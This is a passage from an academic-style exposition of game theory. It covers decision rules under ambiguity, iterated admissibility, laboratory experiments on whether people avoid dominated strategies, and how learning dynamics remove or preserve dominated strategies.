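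Ordinary probabilities can show how confident the players must be about each other's choices to justify the later rounds. Bob gets 1 from meeting Ann at the concert and 3 from meeting her at the match, so the concert is better for him only if he thinks she is more than three times as likely to be there as at the match. Ann gives up a sure 2 for a chance of 3 by going to the concert, so she should go only if she thinks the probability of finding Bob there is above 2/3.

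Suppose she thinks two independent events each have a probability of 0.8: that Bob will dismiss her going to the match, and that he will think of her hoping for the concert. If he goes to the concert only when he does both, the probability of finding him there is 0.64, and she should stay at home. If each probability were 0.9, the product would be 0.81 and she should go.

With layered beliefs, Ann does not make this calculation. Once she assumes that Bob has reasoned correctly, she goes to the concert however much she would lose if he had not. This is reasonable if she has grounds for ranking the possibility that he reasoned correctly above every alternative, but dangerous if she merely thinks it likely. A player with only this weaker belief should stop deleting strategies at the round where the remaining doubt about the other player is large enough to change the choice.

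## Choosing when no single belief can be defended

Ann's decision about the concert depends on the probability of finding Bob there. If it is 0.81, going is worth 2.43 to her, more than the 2 she gets at home. If it is 0.64, going is worth only 1.92. She may have no grounds for preferring either figure, and layered beliefs would not help, because she has no reason to make one figure her main theory and the other a tie-breaker.

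Economists call it ambiguity when the chooser has a set of probability distributions and no reason to single out any of them. An LPS also contains several distributions, but their fixed order settles every comparison between options. Distributions in an unordered set can rank the options differently, and the set gives no basis for following one ranking over another.

Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, describes Daniel Ellsberg's classic evidence that people do not always act on a single belief. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The first preference requires black to be more probable than red, and the second requires the opposite, so no single belief fits both.

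Layered beliefs cannot explain these choices either. Many of Ellsberg's subjects kept the same preferences after he took one black ball out of the urn. Klibanoff reports that people in later studies typically gave up 10 to 20 per cent of a bet's expected value to avoid ambiguity, whereas someone who used a second layer only to break ties would give up nothing. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* notes that many theorists still consider ambiguous beliefs irrational, although Ellsberg found that some thoughtful people stood by their choices after rethinking them against the axioms.

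### A best reply to every belief

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin use sets of beliefs to solve the inclusion-exclusion problem. They adopt Truman Bewley's theory, in which a chooser with a set *M* of beliefs ranks *x* at least as high as *y* only if

EUₚ(*x*) ≥ EUₚ(*y*) for every belief *p* in *M*.

In Bewley's theory, the chooser cannot rank two options when the beliefs disagree about which is better, so the preferences are incomplete. The theory keeps the Archimedean axiom, which a lexicographic probability system (LPS) gives up while keeping preferences complete.

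In Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin's terms, a player

- is rational if her strategy is a best reply to every belief in her set
- is cautious if at least one belief in the set leaves nothing out
- assumes an event if at least one belief in the set has exactly that event as its support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every case in the event and to no others.

They illustrate these definitions with the following game, which shows Ann's payoff first.

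| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays H | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays M | 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Ann plays L | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |

Iterated admissibility deletes D first, because C weakly dominates it. Once D is gone, H and M weakly dominate L for Ann, so the second round deletes L, and no further strategies can be deleted.

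Suppose Ann has a broad belief that gives each of Bob's four strategies probability 1/4, and a narrow belief that gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each. Her set contains these two beliefs and every blend of them. Under the broad belief, all three of her strategies are worth 1. Under the narrow one, H and M are worth 1 and L is worth 1/3. H and M are best under both beliefs, and under every blend, because expected payoffs are linear in beliefs.

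Bob's broad belief gives H, M and L probability 1/3 each, and his narrow belief gives H and M probability 1/2 each. A, B and C are worth 2 under both. D is worth 2/3 under the broad belief and 0 under the narrow one, so he will not play it. The rational strategies are exactly those that survive iterated admissibility.

Ann's broad belief makes her cautious. Her narrow belief covers all of Bob's rational choices and nothing else, so she also assumes that he is rational and cautious, as Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin point out. She can do both because a different belief in her set meets each demand.

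The narrow belief has to cover A, B and C. If Ann could instead be certain of C, all three of her strategies would be worth 1 under that belief, and L would be rational. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin show that this weaker kind of trust, which requires only that some belief give the event probability one, leads to Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure.

### Why the beliefs do not run out

The main theorem uses complete type structures, in which each type now has a set of beliefs and every possible set belongs to some type. In such a structure, rationality and caution with *n* levels of assumption allow exactly the strategies that survive *n* + 1 rounds of deletion. With all levels of assumption, they allow exactly the iteratively admissible strategies.

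A set can hold a separate belief for every level, whereas layered beliefs could run out of layers at this point. For each level, Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin take a belief that covers exactly the strategies and types of Bob's that have met the conditions so far. They collect these beliefs, possibly infinitely many, and add all their blends and limits. Completeness guarantees that some type of Ann's has the resulting set, so she can meet every condition at once. The types can also vary continuously with their beliefs, a property that Keisler and Lee had to give up or work around in their repairs.

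Ann must also have a strategy that is best under all these beliefs. As in the proof for layers, the full-support lemma gives a suitable belief for each round that a strategy survives, but here the beliefs form an unranked set.

As with layers, the result changes if the type structure is incomplete. The rational strategies then form a self-admissible set, so Ann may still stay at home while Bob goes to the match.

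### When the beliefs disagree

The proof constructs Ann's beliefs to suit the strategy. If we start from her beliefs instead, there may be no strategy that suits them all. In the game above, L is worth P(C) + 3P(D). If her broad belief gave D probability 0.4 and the other three strategies 0.2 each, L would be worth 1.4 and would beat H and M. H and M would still do best under her narrow belief, so no strategy would be a best reply to both.

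The same thing happens in the original game between Ann and Bob when D pays 1,000 against R. Suppose one of Ann's beliefs gives L probability 1, which makes U best, and another gives R probability 0.01, which makes D best. With the first belief in her set, she has a rational choice only if no other belief gives R more than 1/1,001. Blume and colleagues' objection to small positive probabilities therefore applies again here, though not to an LPS.

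Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin count a player as rational only if some action is a best reply to all her beliefs. They call a type with such an action decisive, and compare this requirement to the rule that beliefs after a surprise must follow from earlier ones by Bayesian updating wherever possible. The comparison seems too generous to the requirement, because someone who breaks the updating rule has beliefs that do not fit together, while Ann's only failing is to be unsure over a range of beliefs across which her best reply changes.

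A weaker standard would accept a strategy unless some other strategy is better under every belief. At least one strategy always passes that test. But with the prize of 1,000, both U and D would pass, and the theorem would no longer yield iterated admissibility. The account therefore explains how caution and trust can coexist, but not how Ann should choose when they favor different strategies.

Bewley's original theory does give a rule for such cases. The chooser has a default option and leaves it only for one that is better under every belief. With the figures of 0.64 and 0.81, Ann stays at home if that is her default, and goes to the concert if going is her default.

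### Three rules that always give an answer

A market trader thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and can bring umbrellas, sun hats, or snacks, which sell equally well in either weather. The last two columns cover the whole range of beliefs.

| Stock | Rain | Sun | Lowest expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Sun hats | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
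| Snacks | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

No stock is best under every belief. Umbrellas are best if the probability of rain is at least 0.4, and hats are best if it is at most 0.4.

The worst-case rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, picks the option with the highest value of

min EUₚ(*x*), taken over all beliefs *p* in *M*.

The rule chooses snacks, but its choice can depend heavily on the limits of the set of beliefs. If the trader raised the lower limit on the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.35, umbrellas would guarantee an expected payoff of 2.1 and replace snacks. Klibanoff uses the rule to define an equilibrium in which each player's set of beliefs must include the true one. This is Nash equilibrium when every set contains a single belief. If every set contains all possible beliefs, each player maximises the lowest payoff that any opponent could cause.

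Under the regret rule, the trader compares each option with the best one available under the same belief, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. That option is umbrellas, which fall short by at most 1, when rain has probability 0.3 and hats would earn 2.8 and umbrellas 1.8.

The regret from a choice depends on which other options are available. Suppose the trader could also bring ice cream, which earns 10 in the sun and loses 8 in the rain. When rain has probability 0.3, ice cream is worth 4.6, so the largest regret rises to 2.8 for umbrellas and to 2.6 for snacks. Ice cream has a largest regret of 6.8, so the trader will not bring it, but adding it as an option changes the choice from umbrellas to snacks. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends choices that depend on context, arguing that a rational response to ambiguity aims at robustness and may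 legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. That defence is persuasive if the situation fixes the options, but less so if someone else can add an unattractive one to steer the trader.

The remaining rule keeps every option that is best under at least one belief in the set. It keeps umbrellas and hats and drops snacks, because under every belief one of the other two is worth at least 2.4. The trader must still choose between umbrellas and hats, because the evidence does not settle which is better.

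### Why these rules need an admissibility test

Suppose option *a* pays 0 in one state and 1 in another, while option *b* pays 0 in both. Then *a* weakly dominates *b*. If the chooser's set of beliefs includes certainty that the first state is true, both options have a lowest expected payoff of 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The rule that keeps every option that is best under at least one belief in the set also keeps *b*, because both options are best under that certainty.

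The regret rule ranks *a* above *b* when they are the only options, but adding a third option can make them tie. If the third option pays 1 in the first state and −5 in the second, and the set contains every belief, the largest regret is 1 for both *a* and *b* and 6 for the third option.

One remedy for the worst-case rule is to require every belief in the set, including those at its edges, to have full support. The dominating option then has a higher expected payoff under each belief, and so a higher minimum. But Ann could then hold no belief that excludes R, which brings back the inclusion-exclusion problem. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin's rule needs only one full-support belief in the set, because a rational strategy must be a best reply to every belief in it.

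The simpler remedy is to delete weakly dominated options before applying the rule. Klibanoff also modifies the worst-case theory to satisfy an admissibility criterion. However, testing options against mixtures makes sense for a worst-case chooser only if the chooser would use those mixtures. In the trader's table, bringing umbrellas with probability 0.4 and hats with probability 0.6 has an expected payoff of 2.4 in either weather, so this mixture strictly dominates snacks. If the trader deletes snacks for that reason but is unwilling to randomize, the highest guaranteed expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.8.

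### Does aversion to ambiguity justify more choices?

An option is justifiable if it is best under some belief. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, ask how the set of justifiable options changes as a chooser comes to dislike ambiguity more. They use a smoother rule than the worst case. The chooser gives each distribution *p* a weight μ(*p*), and values an option at

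φ⁻¹( Σ μ(*p*) · φ(EUₚ(*x*)) ).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. The more φ curves downwards, the more the chooser dislikes options whose expected payoff varies from one distribution to another.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that a more curved φ never removes an option from the justifiable set and may add some. In their example, one risky option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, another pays the reverse, and a safe option always pays 1/3. Each of the two possible distributions makes one state certain, and φ(*v*) = *v*^(1/θ). With equal weights on the two distributions, each risky option is worth (1/2)^θ, so the safe option becomes justifiable once θ reaches log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Fewer weightings then support the risky options, but they remain justifiable because a chooser who gives all the weight to one state prefers the option that pays there,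 whatever the value of θ.

This pattern does not extend to the worst-case rule, although that rule is the limit of the smooth one as aversion grows. An added option that pays 2/7 in one state and 6/7 in the other is worth 4/7 with equal weights and is best for a chooser who is neutral about ambiguity. A worst-case chooser never picks it, because the safe option guarantees more if both states are possible, and a risky option pays 1 if only one is. Raising the 2/7 to 1/3 makes the added option weakly dominate the safe one. The worst-case rule can then justify the safe option through a tie, but the smooth rule never can.

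Much also depends on whether tossing a coin reduces ambiguity. Howard Raiffa argued that it does. If an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportion, someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back will win with probability one half whatever the proportion. Calford (2020), in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, describes a woman who cannot remember which of two places she agreed to meet someone at. She could toss a coin, but once she had dressed for the place it chose, she would face the same ambiguity as before, as the trader does once the van is loaded.

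Calford represents this difference by a number δ between 0 and 1. The chooser values a mixture at δ times the worst-case expected payoff of the whole mixture, plus (1 − δ) times the average of its parts' separate worst cases. For the trader's mixture, the worst-case expected payoff is 2.4 and the average is 1.44, so the mixture is better than snacks only if δ is above 7/12. Calford proves that a higher δ never increases the number of strategies left after players iteratively eliminate unjustifiable ones. At δ = 1, they keep exactly the strategies that expected-utility players would keep. In data from earlier experiments, about 30 per cent of subjects do not fit δ = 1.

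Related work mostly suggests larger sets. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, find that ambiguity aversion increases the number of equilibria compatible with players sharing the same ambiguous beliefs. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games* uses beliefs that need not add up like probabilities, and concludes that strictly dominated strategies are never rational but that players cannot eliminate them in rounds. An analyst who does not know how players feel about ambiguity and randomizing should therefore be slow to delete a strategy that only a mixture dominates.

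### Deleting strategies by regret

In *Iterated regret minimization*, Halpern and Pass (2012) propose a procedure that uses no probabilities. Each player calculates the largest regret each strategy could produce across everything the others might do, and keeps only the strategies for which it is smallest. The players then recalculate their regrets in the smaller game and repeat the process until no more strategies are deleted.

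In the game where two sellers each ask 1, 2, 3 or 4, the regrets are as follows.

| Own price | Rival asks 4 | Rival asks 3 | Rival asks 2 | Rival asks 1 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first round keeps the prices 3 and 2. Asking 2 is best against either price, so after the second round both sellers ask 2 and expect 1 each. Under iterated admissibility, they ask 1 and expect 0.5 each.

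The gap grows with the number of prices. If the sellers can ask any whole number of cents from 1 to 400, the largest regret from asking *p* is the larger of *p* − 2, when the rival asks one cent less, and 399 − *p*, when the rival asks 400. Prices of 200 and 201 tie for the smallest value, 199, and the next round removes 201. Both sellers therefore ask 200 cents, whereas under iterated admissibility they ask one cent.

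Halpern and Pass present the procedure as a better match for experimental behaviour in several games, including price competition and bargaining. Its weakness is that the surviving strategies need not be good replies to each other. A seller who knows that the rival will ask 200 earns 199 by asking 199 and only 100 on average by asking 200. The rule therefore suits a first encounter with a rival whose reasoning is unknown, but it is harder to defend once each seller knows that the other is using it. *A Plausibility Model for Regret Games* (2017) justifies the procedure in terms of beliefs, by redefining a rational player as one who believes that she is not playing a regret-dominated strategy. This justification is similar to those for iterated admissibility, but sellers still have an incentive to undercut each other.

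### Matching the rule to what the chooser knows

The right rule depends on why the chooser lacks a single belief, and on what happens if the choice turns out badly.

| What the chooser knows | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Evidence supports one set of probabilities | Highest expected payoff |
| There is a reason to rank some possibilities below all others, but not to give them odds | Layered beliefs |
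| Several beliefs are defensible, and one option is best under all of them | That option |
| The beliefs disagree, and a low payoff would do lasting harm | Highest worst-case expected payoff |
| The beliefs disagree, the menu is fixed, and the aim is to stay close to the best available result | Smallest maximum regret |
| The beliefs disagree, and the choice can wait or pass to someone better informed | Keep every option that is best under some belief |
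| The opponent is cautious and trusts others to be cautious too | Iterated admissibility |
| Nothing is known about how the opponent reasons | One round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, then the worst-case or regret rule |

Whichever rule applies, the chooser should first remove any option that another single option weakly dominates, since doing so costs nothing under any belief.

Under the worst-case rule, Ann should stay at home, because the concert might be worth only 1.92. Under the regret rule, she should go, because she would fall short by at most 0.08 if she went and by as much as 0.43 if she stayed. Before choosing between the rules, she could try to narrow the range. She only needs to know whether the probability that Bob will be at the concert is above 2/3, and a message to one of his friends might settle that.

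## Checking whether people avoid dominated choices

Ann could also consider how people in Bob's position usually behave. He will settle on the concert only if he rules out her going to the match, which is strictly dominated for her. Economists have run many experiments on whether people avoid their own dominated options and whether they expect others to do the same.

A subject in the laboratory may choose a dominated option because she slipped or misunderstood the rules. Or she may care what the others earn, in which case her payoff is not just the money in the table. If the option is only weakly dominated, she may also be certain that the case in which it does worse will never arise. No belief makes a strictly dominated option optimal, so only weak dominance tests caution.

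### Bidding above one's value

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one bid in private, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth $10 to Ann, bidding $10 weakly dominates every other bid. The table compares bids of $10 and $12.

| Highest rival bid | Ann's gain if she bids $10 | Ann's gain if she bids $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 1 | 1 |
| $11 | 0 | −1 |
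| $13 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $8 would also be a mistake, because she would miss a gain of $1 if a rival bid $9. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch treat this auction as a leading example of people missing a strategy that is best whatever others do.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Each student started with $10 and in every round received a random value between $0 and $28.30 for the item. With five bidders, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent were within five cents of it, and 6 per cent were below. With ten bidders, the figures were 58, 33 and 10 per cent. Only two of the 21 students settled on bidding exactly their value for at least the last five rounds.

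The students took at least some account of the rules. When the winner had to pay her own bid, about 90 per cent of bids were below the bidder's value. When she had to pay the third-highest bid, which makes it sensible to bid above one's value, more than 80 per cent were above it.

The bidders were also very unlikely to have been certain that the harmful case would never arise, because they saw all the bids and values after every auction, and winners lost money about a quarter of the time. But with five bidders, any one bidder lost money in only about 5 per cent of rounds. Kagel and Levin think this feedback was too weak to correct the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost.

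They found little support for two other explanations. The overbidding did not depend on the value drawn, which counts against the idea that bidders with low values bid too much to make the winner pay more. A simple love of winning does not fit the evidence either, because bidders in earlier auctions with an openly rising price stopped overbidding after a few rounds.

### Making the better choice easier to see

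In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the price is $8 and the item is worth $10 to Ann, leaving now gives her $0, while staying in until $10 gives her at least $0. Once the price passes $10, staying in can only lose her money. Economists call a strategy obviously dominant if, wherever it first departs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. Bidding $10 in the sealed auction is not obviously dominant, because it might earn nothing while a bid of $12 might win at a price of $1. Ann therefore has to compare the two bids case by case.

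A 2015 experiment on this difference placed 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds, half of the groups in the sealed auction and half in the clock auction. Each student's value was a common amount between $10 and $110 plus a private amount of up to $20.

The students also played a game with four cash prizes, worth between nothing and $1.25. In one version, they knew their own priority scores and submitted ranked lists, and a computer then gave each student in turn the highest-ranked prize left on her list. In the other version, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Listing the prizes from most to least valuable is weakly dominant, and picking the most valuable prize left is obviously dominant.

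| Game | Measure of error | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Average distance from the correct price | $8.04 | $4.99 |
| Rising clock | Average distance from the correct price | $3.19 | $1.77 |
| Ranked lists | Games with the wrong outcome | 43% | 29% |
| Taking turns | Games with the wrong outcome | 8% | 7% |

The correct price is the one that would have resulted if everyone had played the dominant strategy. Five rounds of practice reduced the average error in the sealed auction by 38 per cent, while the clock reduced it by 60 per cent from the start. The errors in the sealed auction mattered, since a winner could expect a profit of only about $4 under correct play. The clock also roughly halved the errors in an unfamiliar auction that added a random charge to the price, so the students' familiarity with ordinary auctions cannot fully explain the clock's effect.

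The game with prizes makes concern for others a less likely cause, because the four prizes have the same total value however the students divide them. A student with a low priority score might still have been careless about the top of her list because she expected the best prizes to be gone. A wrong list would then do no harm, but many of the mistakes lost students money. When 404 other students played once for prizes of up to $15, those who submitted wrong lists lost $2.30 on average. The outcome was wrong in 40 per cent of games with lists and 8 per cent of games with turns, so higher stakes did little to prevent errors.

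The reason the clock helps is less certain. A later experiment reused the Ohio materials but separated the effect of bidding as the price rises from the effect of the feedback bidders receive. Bidding as the price rises made no significant difference, and almost all of the improvement came from the feedback. This counts against obvious dominance as the explanation for the auction results, but a better presentation can still prevent most of the errors.

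### How far people trust each other's reasoning

Ann can bid her true value even if everyone else overbids, but to delete a strategy in the second round, she has to predict what the others will do. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used ring games to measure how many steps of this kind people take.

In a four-player ring game, each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one other player's. Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's on Carol's, Carol's on Dan's, and Dan's on Ann's. Dan has a strictly dominant strategy, so he does not need to predict Ann's choice. Kneeland used two versions of the game that differ only in Dan's payoffs, which make a different strategy dominant in each. A rational Dan changes his choice between versions. Carol's payoffs stay the same, so she has a reason to change only if she expects Dan to. Bob has a reason to change only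 if he expects Carol to anticipate Dan's change, and Ann only if she expects Bob to anticipate Carol's.

Each subject played all four positions in both versions, eight games in all. Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) includes the instructions, a quiz on the rules, and a second treatment to check whether the order of the games mattered. The main assumption is that people who reason only a certain number of steps do not react to payoff changes further round the ring.

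Kneeland classified 93 per cent of subjects as rational and 71 per cent as both rational and confident that others are too. The share fell to 44 per cent for those who also believed that others held this belief, and to 22 per cent with one more level of belief. These are the probabilities that an opponent picked at random from this group reasons through at least one, two, three or four rounds of deletion.

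Kneeland's percentages are for *strict* dominance. A round of weak dominance also requires the opponent to be cautious, so the percentages are more likely to overstate than understate how many people would complete the same number of weak rounds.

The percentages also depend on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect a subject's measured level of reasoning enough to invalidate the result, and they designed a new class of ring games to address this. In another experiment, many more subjects appeared to reason only a step or two when the best replies were in rows of the payoff table that contained zeros and had the lowest totals. Subjects who avoid zeros may therefore appear unable to follow the reasoning.

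A subject who shows a low level of reasoning in a ring game may be unable to reason further, or she may doubt that the others can. Some experimenters separate these explanations by replacing the other players with computers that subjects know to be fully rational, which also removes any concern for the others' earnings. The distinction hardly matters for predicting an opponent's choice, but it matters for changing that choice, because reassuring Bob about Ann's reasoning can help only if he can follow it.

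### A game cut into pieces

Abreu and Matsushima devised a method for leading players to almost any outcome by having them delete strictly dominated strategies in many small steps. Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that real people would complete all the steps. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the method at Pennsylvania State University.

In one version, each of two players submits a sequence of eight colours, each red or blue. At each place in the sequence, each player earns 60 points if both chose red, 30 if both chose blue, and nothing if the colours differ. The player whose first red comes earlier loses 90 points, and both lose 90 if their first reds come at the same place.

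Starting with red is strictly dominated. If the other player also starts with red, switching the first choice to blue loses 60 points but avoids the fine of 90. If the other player starts with blue, the switch gains 30 points for matching and cannot increase the fine. Once both players have ruled out starting with red, they can rule out red in second place by the same argument, and so on. After eight rounds, only the sequence of eight blues is left, although both players would have earned more by always choosing red, even after the fines.

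The experiment had three sessions of 30 subjects each, which used sequences of four, eight and twelve choices respectively. Subjects played 14 paid rounds against changing opponents and earned $12.60 on average. With eight or twelve choices, at least 95 per cent of sequences included a blue choice, but only about one in thirty was entirely blue in the last seven rounds. Subjects typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red, however long the sequence was.

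Subjects who stopped there may have been reasoning well, since a player who expected others to stop after three steps had good reason to stop after four. Against someone who switches to red after three blues, eight blues earn 90 points, 30 for each of the first three places and nothing afterwards. Switching after four blues earns 330 points, because it avoids the fine and matches the other player's reds in the last four places. At the experiment's exchange rate, carrying the deletions to the end would cost 60 cents per game against such an opponent.

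Players may also choose blue without reasoning through the deletion steps. With four choices, the fine is too small for the deletion argument to work, yet by the last round 29 of the 30 sequences were entirely blue. Sefton and Yavaş therefore could not tell how much of the early blue play in the longer sequences came from deletion rather than from a wish to avoid the fine.

They then changed the payoffs so that both players would be better off with all blues, although red was the safer choice. This shared interest helped, but not enough to make the prediction reliable. With twelve choices, 38 per cent of sequences were now entirely blue, but with eight, there were none by the final round.

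Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, repeated the first test with sequences of ten choices and a computerised procedure. Across the paid rounds, their 86 subjects submitted undominated strategies 95 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent of games ended with the predicted outcome. The share of games that did so rose from none of the 43 in the first paid round to 30 per cent in the last. Subjects again began with three or four of the predicted choices on average and made more of them as the rounds went on.

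The improvement varied greatly between sessions. In the last seven rounds, players in one session reached the predicted outcome in 59 per cent of games, while those in two other sessions never reached it. The number of rounds people have played is therefore a poor guide to how far they will carry the reasoning, and a player would learn more from watching their own group.

Katok and colleagues also had 88 other subjects choose in turn, so that each could see the other's earlier choices. This version requires backward induction instead of simultaneous deletion. Some theorists expected people to find it easier, but only 10 per cent of the games reached the predicted outcome. Taking turns did not help here as it had with the prizes, perhaps because each player still had to look ahead through many later choices.

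Results from other games suggest a similar limit. Katok and colleagues report that Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta found high compliance with the predicted outcome when reaching it took one or two rounds of deletion, but much lower compliance when it took three.

### Inferring plans from a sacrifice

Some experiments test predictions that rest on weak dominance in the later rounds. In the game with the concert and the match, Bob has to infer Ann's plan from her decision to give up a sure 2. A related game removes the option of staying at home but lets Ann publicly throw away 1 before they choose. The other payoffs stay the same, so Ann still gets 3 from meeting Bob at the concert and 1 from meeting him at the match. Iterated admissibility then proceeds as follows:

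1. Ann will not throw away 1 and go to the match, because this earns her at most 0. Keeping the money and going to the concert never does worse and sometimes does better.
2. If Bob sees her throw away 1, he should therefore go to the concert.
3. Ann can now count on 2 by throwing away 1 and going to the concert. Keeping the money and going to the match earns at most 1, so she drops it.
4. Bob should therefore go to the concert even if she keeps the money.
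5. Ann keeps the money, goes to the concert and gets 3.

Ann gets her favourite outcome just by having the chance to waste money. Steps 2 and 4 rely on weak dominance because Bob's reply to an action doesn't matter if Ann doesn't take it.

People rarely seem to reason this far. Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that the result depended heavily on how they presented the game. The player who could burn money gained no advantage when subjects saw a single payoff table. She did gain one when they saw the moves in order, but it came from moving first and not from the inference about her plans.

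An experiment with 96 students in Wrocław, Poland, produced more favourable evidence for the early steps of iterated deletion. The experimenters replaced the payoff table with pictures, and the students practised the basic game before playing the version in which the first mover could burn, or give up, a point. First movers burned the point in more than a third of rounds. Burning it made them more likely to get their preferred outcome, and the effect was larger than in a control treatment in which they did not know which of their actions would burn the point. The second movers therefore seem to have responded to the intention behind the sacrifice. But full iterated deletion implies that nobody should burn a point, so the frequent burning suggests that many first movers stopped partway through the deletions.

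*Limitations of dominance and forward induction* (Brandts and Holt, 1995) studied games in which a player can give up a sure payoff, as Ann does when she leaves home. The results supported forward induction only in a very simple game where it amounts to deleting dominated strategies. In another experiment with a sure payoff, subjects almost never reached the outcome selected by iterated weak dominance, which was an unequal division that favoured the first player.

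A failure of this kind can come from either player. Evdokimov and Rustichini asked subjects about their reasoning in a game like the one with the concert and the match. First movers often understood what giving up the sure payoff would signal, but were not confident that the other player would. Such a player may stay at home even though she has followed the argument.

None of these experiments changed a strictly dominated strategy into a weakly dominated one while keeping the rest of the game the same. A direct test of caution would do this by adding a case in which the dominated strategy ties with the one that dominates it. Experimenters would also ask subjects how likely they thought the other cases were, to distinguish those who neglected a possibility from those who misunderstood the game.

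### How many rounds Ann can expect of Bob

Ann can use Kneeland's percentages to estimate roughly how likely Bob is to be at the concert. If he goes whenever he is one of the 71 per cent who are rational and expect others to be, the probability that he is there is just above the 2/3 she needs. But if only nine in ten of these people would think of her hoping to meet them, the probability falls to 0.64 and she should stay at home, unless enough of the others would go for other reasons.

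When strangers play a new game, the evidence supports relying on one round of deletion if the dominated strategy is easy to recognise. A second round is reasonable if the dominance is strict and a wrong guess would do little harm. A third round relies on reasoning that fewer than half of Kneeland's subjects showed. Even one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies can fail when people have to work out for themselves when a dominated bid would hurt them, as in the sealed-bid auctions. Ann would have better grounds for relying on more rounds if she had seen Bob reason correctly in similar games.

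## Checking whether learning by trial and error removes dominated choices

A player can stop using a dominated strategy without any reasoning, because it has done worse in the past. If experience removed the same strategies as rounds of deletion, Ann could rely on an experienced Bob to avoid them without asking how he thinks. In most models of learning, experience removes strictly dominated strategies, though this can take a very long time when a strategy becomes dominated only after others are deleted. Weakly dominated strategies often survive because the learner stops meeting the cases in which they do worse.

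### How R survives in the game between Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob play their game repeatedly, and each keeps a score for every strategy, which is the total it would have earned so far. They play each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, use this rule as their starting point. If the rounds are so short that play changes continuously, the probability *x* of a strategy follows the replicator equation:

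rate of change of *x* = *x* · (expected payoff of the strategy − the player's average payoff).

Taylor and Jonker introduced this equation in 1978 to describe evolution, where *x* is the share of a population that uses the strategy. Results about evolving populations therefore also apply to learners of this kind.

Let *d* be the probability that Ann plays D, and *r* the probability that Bob plays R. L earns Bob 1 and R earns him 1 − *d*, while U earns Ann 1 − *r* and D earns her *r*. The logarithm of the odds between two strategies changes at the same rate as the difference between their scores, so

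rate of change of ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] = −*d*

rate of change of ln[*d*/(1 − *d*)] = −(1 − 2*r*).

R loses ground to L for as long as Ann plays D at all. But suppose *r* starts at some value *r*₀ below one half. It can only fall from there, so the log-odds of D fall at a rate of at least 1 − 2*r*₀, and D dies out exponentially. If *d* starts at *d*₀, the sum of *d* over all future time is at most

[*d*₀/(1 − *d*₀)] / (1 − 2*r*₀).

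This is a finite number, and it limits how far the log-odds of R can ever fall. R therefore survives.

The two equations also keep the product *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) constant, so the starting values determine how often Bob ends up playing R. If Ann starts by playing D half the time and Bob starts by playing R 40 per cent of the time, the product is 0.12. Once D has gone, *r*(1 − *r*) must equal 0.12, so Bob keeps playing R about 14 per cent of the time for ever. This doesn't lower his payoff, because L and R both give him 1 against U, but it lowers Ann's payoff from U to 0.86 instead of 1.

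R also survives if it starts above one half. If Bob starts by playing R 90 per cent of the time, D rises to 82 per cent before it declines, and R ends at 4.7 per cent. Bob plays R less often in the end if he makes that mistake more often at the start, because his mistakes keep D in play for longer.

R would disappear if it were strictly dominated. If Bob's payoff from R against U were 0.9 instead of 1, the log-odds of R would fall at a rate of at least 0.1 whatever Ann did, so the odds would halve at least once every seven units of time.

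### What holds in other games

Both halves of this example are instances of older results. Akin and Nachbar gave the earliest evolutionary versions of the first. *Inertial game dynamics and applications to constrained optimization* (2013) reports that Samuelson and Zhang built on their work in 1992 to show that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation whenever every strategy is present at the start. For the second half, *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) cites Samuelson (1993), among others, for the finding that weakly dominated strategies may survive even in games with two players and two strategies each.

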